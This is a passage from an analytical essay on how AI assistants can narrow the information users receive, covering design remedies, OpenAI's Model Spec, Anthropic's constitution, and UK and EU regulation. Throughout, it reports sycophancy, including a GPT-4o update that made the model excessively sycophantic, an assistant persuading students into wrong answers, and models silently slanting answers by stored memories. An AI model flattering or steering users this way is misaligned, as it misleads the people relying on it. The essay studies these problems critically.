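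Telling an assistant to oppose the user has worked less well. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw such chatbots as highly biased and preferred ones that validated them, so a company that used this design might lose users to a more agreeable rival. Opposition can also inform people poorly. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people found the rule less often when the chatbot chose examples to contradict their guesses than when it chose them at random. An assistant that covers the important points whatever the user thinks should avoid both problems.

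An assistant could also report disagreement between its sources instead of blending them. Google already has conflicts it could report, since its AI Overviews and Featured Snippets sometimes disagree on the same page. An assistant that detected such a conflict could, for example, name two health services and say that their advice on ibuprofen differs. Readers would still need to know which advice is newer or better supported, because telling them only that sources disagree might just confuse them.

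Extra links are a weaker remedy because people rarely open them. The links may even discourage people from checking an answer. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random.

An assistant can also state what its answer leaves out. An answer about heat pumps could end with "This does not cover insulation, radiator size or planning rules." That one line gives the user the terms they need for a follow-up question. But an assistant can list only the omissions it can identify, so the line would not mention a page its searches never found. Readers might also assume the list is complete.

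Designers could ask people to commit to their own answer first, so that they notice when the assistant disagrees, but this alone is unlikely to be enough. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered every question before discussing it, yet the assistant still talked many of them into wrong answers. Because all the students answered first, the experiments cannot show whether doing so gave them some protection.

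Committing to a view can also backfire if the assistant is given that view. In the number puzzle, an ordinary chatbot that had people's guesses was about as unhelpful as one instructed to confirm them. A safer design would store the user's view where the model cannot access it until it has answered.

### Controls that users lack

Clark and colleagues examined the products and published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Both companies let users write custom instructions, but neither offered specific controls for balancing perspectives, expressing uncertainty or setting citation standards. Users also had no way to check whether the assistant had followed their instructions.

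Clark and colleagues describe what a user wants as a profile with three parts:

E = ⟨r, p, t⟩

The number r, from 0 to 1, sets how the user weighs the risk of error against the risk of missing something. A user who sets r near 0 wants only well-established claims about ibuprofen and accepts that the answer may miss something, while a user who sets it near 1 wants everything that might matter and accepts some mistakes. The second part of the profile, p, ranks the possible answers by how well they suit the user, and t lists the aids the user wants, such as citations. The assistant has the same kind of profile, and a problem arises when the two profiles differ by more than an acceptable threshold.

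The researchers collected 128 sets of custom instructions from Reddit to see what people try to control. Of these, 92.1% addressed at least one of ten difficulties in getting knowledge from a chatbot, such as sycophancy, unreliable citations or too few viewpoints, and 80.3% addressed several. People who share instructions on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic and less satisfied than most users, so these figures don't measure how many people want more control.

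Some of the instructions could narrow the answers. Many users told the assistant to drop disclaimers, which might also remove a caveat they need. Others told it to act as the most qualified expert on the subject, and Clark and colleagues note that this often reduces an answer to one person's perspective.

One paper proposes an interface with lasting settings, labels that show how the settings affected each answer, and examples that explain the trade-offs. The interface would also learn a user's habits and suggest changes to the settings. The paper does not report a test with users. It acknowledges that tailoring answers to preferences can produce sycophancy. Automatic suggestions seem especially prone to this.

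Stored memories are easier to inspect than a model's training. In the study that CJR described, ChatGPT had stored about 26 memories per person, which someone could read in a few minutes. But reading them would not show how they had changed a particular answer. A button that regenerated the answer without the memories would let the user compare the two versions, though it would mean generating and reading a second answer. Some of the differences would be due to chance, because answers vary anyway.

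### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in its Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

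The new rules address answers slanted by what the model remembers about a user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example in which a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give the arguments of the decision's supporters and critics, and should not silently adopt a Democratic point of view. Users can still request a partisan answer, but according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model must not infer such a request from a guess about what they want to hear.

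OpenAI is less clear about when a model should reveal that it has used personal information. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. But Mowshowitz summarises the general advice as using such information silently or naturally where possible, and users can't correct assumptions they don't see.

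The new document also covers independent judgement. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as their decision.

The October 2025 version had a broader rule that prohibited models from steering people in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" (OpenAI, 2025). It also described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice.

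These protections were weaker in products that other companies built on OpenAI's model. The 2025 rules let a developer instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the app's users might not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, the model was not supposed to let outside customisation cause omissions that could keep people from forming an informed opinion.

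Anthropic's constitution, which serves a similar purpose for Claude, is more explicit about effects on a whole population. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and avoid contributing to the homogenisation of views, because Claude talks to so many people. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. OpenAI's approach is easier to audit in cases like the Supreme Court example, since researchers can ask the same question with and without the stored remark and compare the arguments the assistant gives. Homogenisation is harder to detect, because an assistant can give a balanced answer in every conversation and still give everyone the same few arguments.

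Models do not always follow their developers' rules. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow the new document. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models follow their developers' rules, reports that significant gaps remain, citing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited this. Jain and colleagues' experiment was an informal test of the same problem, and memory profiles had a clear effect only on the older of the two OpenAI models tested. Both models predate the October 2026 rules.

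### Regulators and publishers

The European Union now has some power over how ChatGPT selects sources, because the Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to freedom of information. An assessment could examine whether answers rely on too few sources or leave out important facts. But OpenAI carries out the assessment itself, and the law sets no minimum range of sources or claims.

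In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom published a discussion paper in November 2025 on "answer engines", meaning AI systems that replace a list of search results with one answer. According to a commentary by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, Ofcom identified four risks:

- Answers can lose context and obscure their sources.
- A conversational style can make people trust wrong answers more.
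- Sycophantic answers can reinforce people's existing views.
- Users can extract harmful information by spreading a request over several searches.

The first three directly concern containment, but British law does little about them. The ODI argues that the Online Safety Act does not clearly cover AI chatbots and that an independent answer engine has no duties under it. This probably overstates the gap in the law, since Ofcom said in 2024 that chatbots which search several websites count as search services. However, the Act focuses on illegal content and physical or psychological injury, so it would usually not cover a lawful answer that leaves someone badly informed. Data protection law restricts automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and a single incomplete answer is unlikely to qualify.

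The ODI suggests requiring companies to give Ofcom risk assessments that cover sycophancy, with independent audits. These measures would work better with agreed tests, so the ODI recommends developing shared benchmarks first. CitizenQuery-UK, an existing benchmark, tests answers about benefits, tax and legal entitlements. Even strong models varied in reliability on it and seldom declined to answer. A test for narrowing would also need to check what correct answers leave out.

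A second proposal would require companies to show that they prevent "systematic belief reinforcement". This could do harm if regulators measured only whether an assistant agrees with people. An assistant should reinforce someone's correct belief that vaccines are safe. A better test would be whether the assistant gives the same important facts to people who start with different beliefs.

Regulators could require companies to disclose all the pages an assistant consulted, including those it did not cite. Few people would read the list, but researchers and publishers could use it to find out which sources the assistant regularly leaves out. The list would still omit pages that the assistant's searches did not return.

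Giving publishers more control can both widen and narrow the range of information. If they can keep their pages out of AI answers without disappearing from ordinary search, they can bargain for payment and may be able to keep funding new work. In the meantime, every publisher that opts out, as Reuters and the BBC have done with Gemini, leaves the assistant with fewer sources. Payment can bring them back, but AI companies may find it easier to make deals with a few large outlets than with thousands of small ones.

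### Would broader answers create false balance?

False balance means presenting a weak position as if it were as well supported as a strong one. An assistant instructed to always give both sides might tell a worried parent that scientists are divided on whether vaccines cause autism. This answer would contain more viewpoints than a plain "no" but leave the parent worse informed.

OpenAI's 2025 rules tried to prevent this. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On questions with several reasonable perspectives, it should give the best arguments for each and divide attention according to how widely people accept each view and how strong its evidence is. Where there is no valid opposing view, as in the rules' example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should answer plainly.

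That example is easy. A harder case is a belief that many people hold but little evidence supports, and the rules did not specify how to weigh acceptance against evidence. Mowshowitz criticizes the 2026 version on similar grounds, because he finds that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

Wikipedia's policy, as Clark and colleagues describe it, is to include major viewpoints that are easy to cite and significant minority views that have prominent advocates. The ODI considers Wikipedia evidence that proportionate neutrality can work on a large scale without false balance. Clark and colleagues warn that the policy may be too restrictive for chatbots. Patients who notice a new side effect, for example, may not yet have a prominent advocate. Wikipedia's editors can also challenge one another's decisions in public, whereas usually only one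 person sees a chatbot's answer.

Adding missing viewpoints can give fringe opinions undeserved weight, but adding missing facts carries much less of this risk. For example, telling someone that the advice on ibuprofen changes at a certain stage of pregnancy does not promote a fringe opinion.

### Will people read longer answers?

A broader answer doesn't help people who stop reading before they reach the new information. Designers can often avoid this by replacing minor facts with the new information instead of adding text. In the earlier scoring example, the answer with two claims about ibuprofen scored higher than the one with five because both of its claims were important.

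Some questions have too many important points to explain in a short answer. If a household asks about a heat pump and there are ten things to consider, an assistant could name all ten in one sentence and explain only the four that matter most to that household. The user would learn less about the other six but would know to ask about them. Designers would need to test whether people do ask, since a list of unexplained terms is easy to skip.

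### Who decides which views to include?

Whoever sets the rules for how wide a range of information assistants provide gains influence over what millions of people read. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable, and proposes ways to approximate it. This influence would remain even without rules, because an assistant must still select what to include, and its selection would then depend on its training data and its developer's unstated preferences.

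OpenAI has tried to give the public some say in how its models behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some rules where they did not. OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which changes to make. Surveys also do little to protect unpopular views, since most respondents will not hold them.

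Governments are not obviously better placed to decide. For high-risk topics such as elections and public health emergencies, the ODI suggests an equivalent of Britain's impartiality rules for broadcasters, which require a sufficient range of views but not strict neutrality. Wrong or missing information on these topics can do great harm, but governments also have strong reasons to favour their own account of them, as China's rules for chatbots show.

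Requiring companies to disclose their practices gives a government less power than requiring them to include particular views. Regulators could make companies publish their rules for selecting information, report the sources they exclude and let independent researchers test the answers, without deciding what an answer about an election should contain. People could then compare assistants and switch. This helps only if the alternatives differ, and models from competing companies often produce the same arguments.
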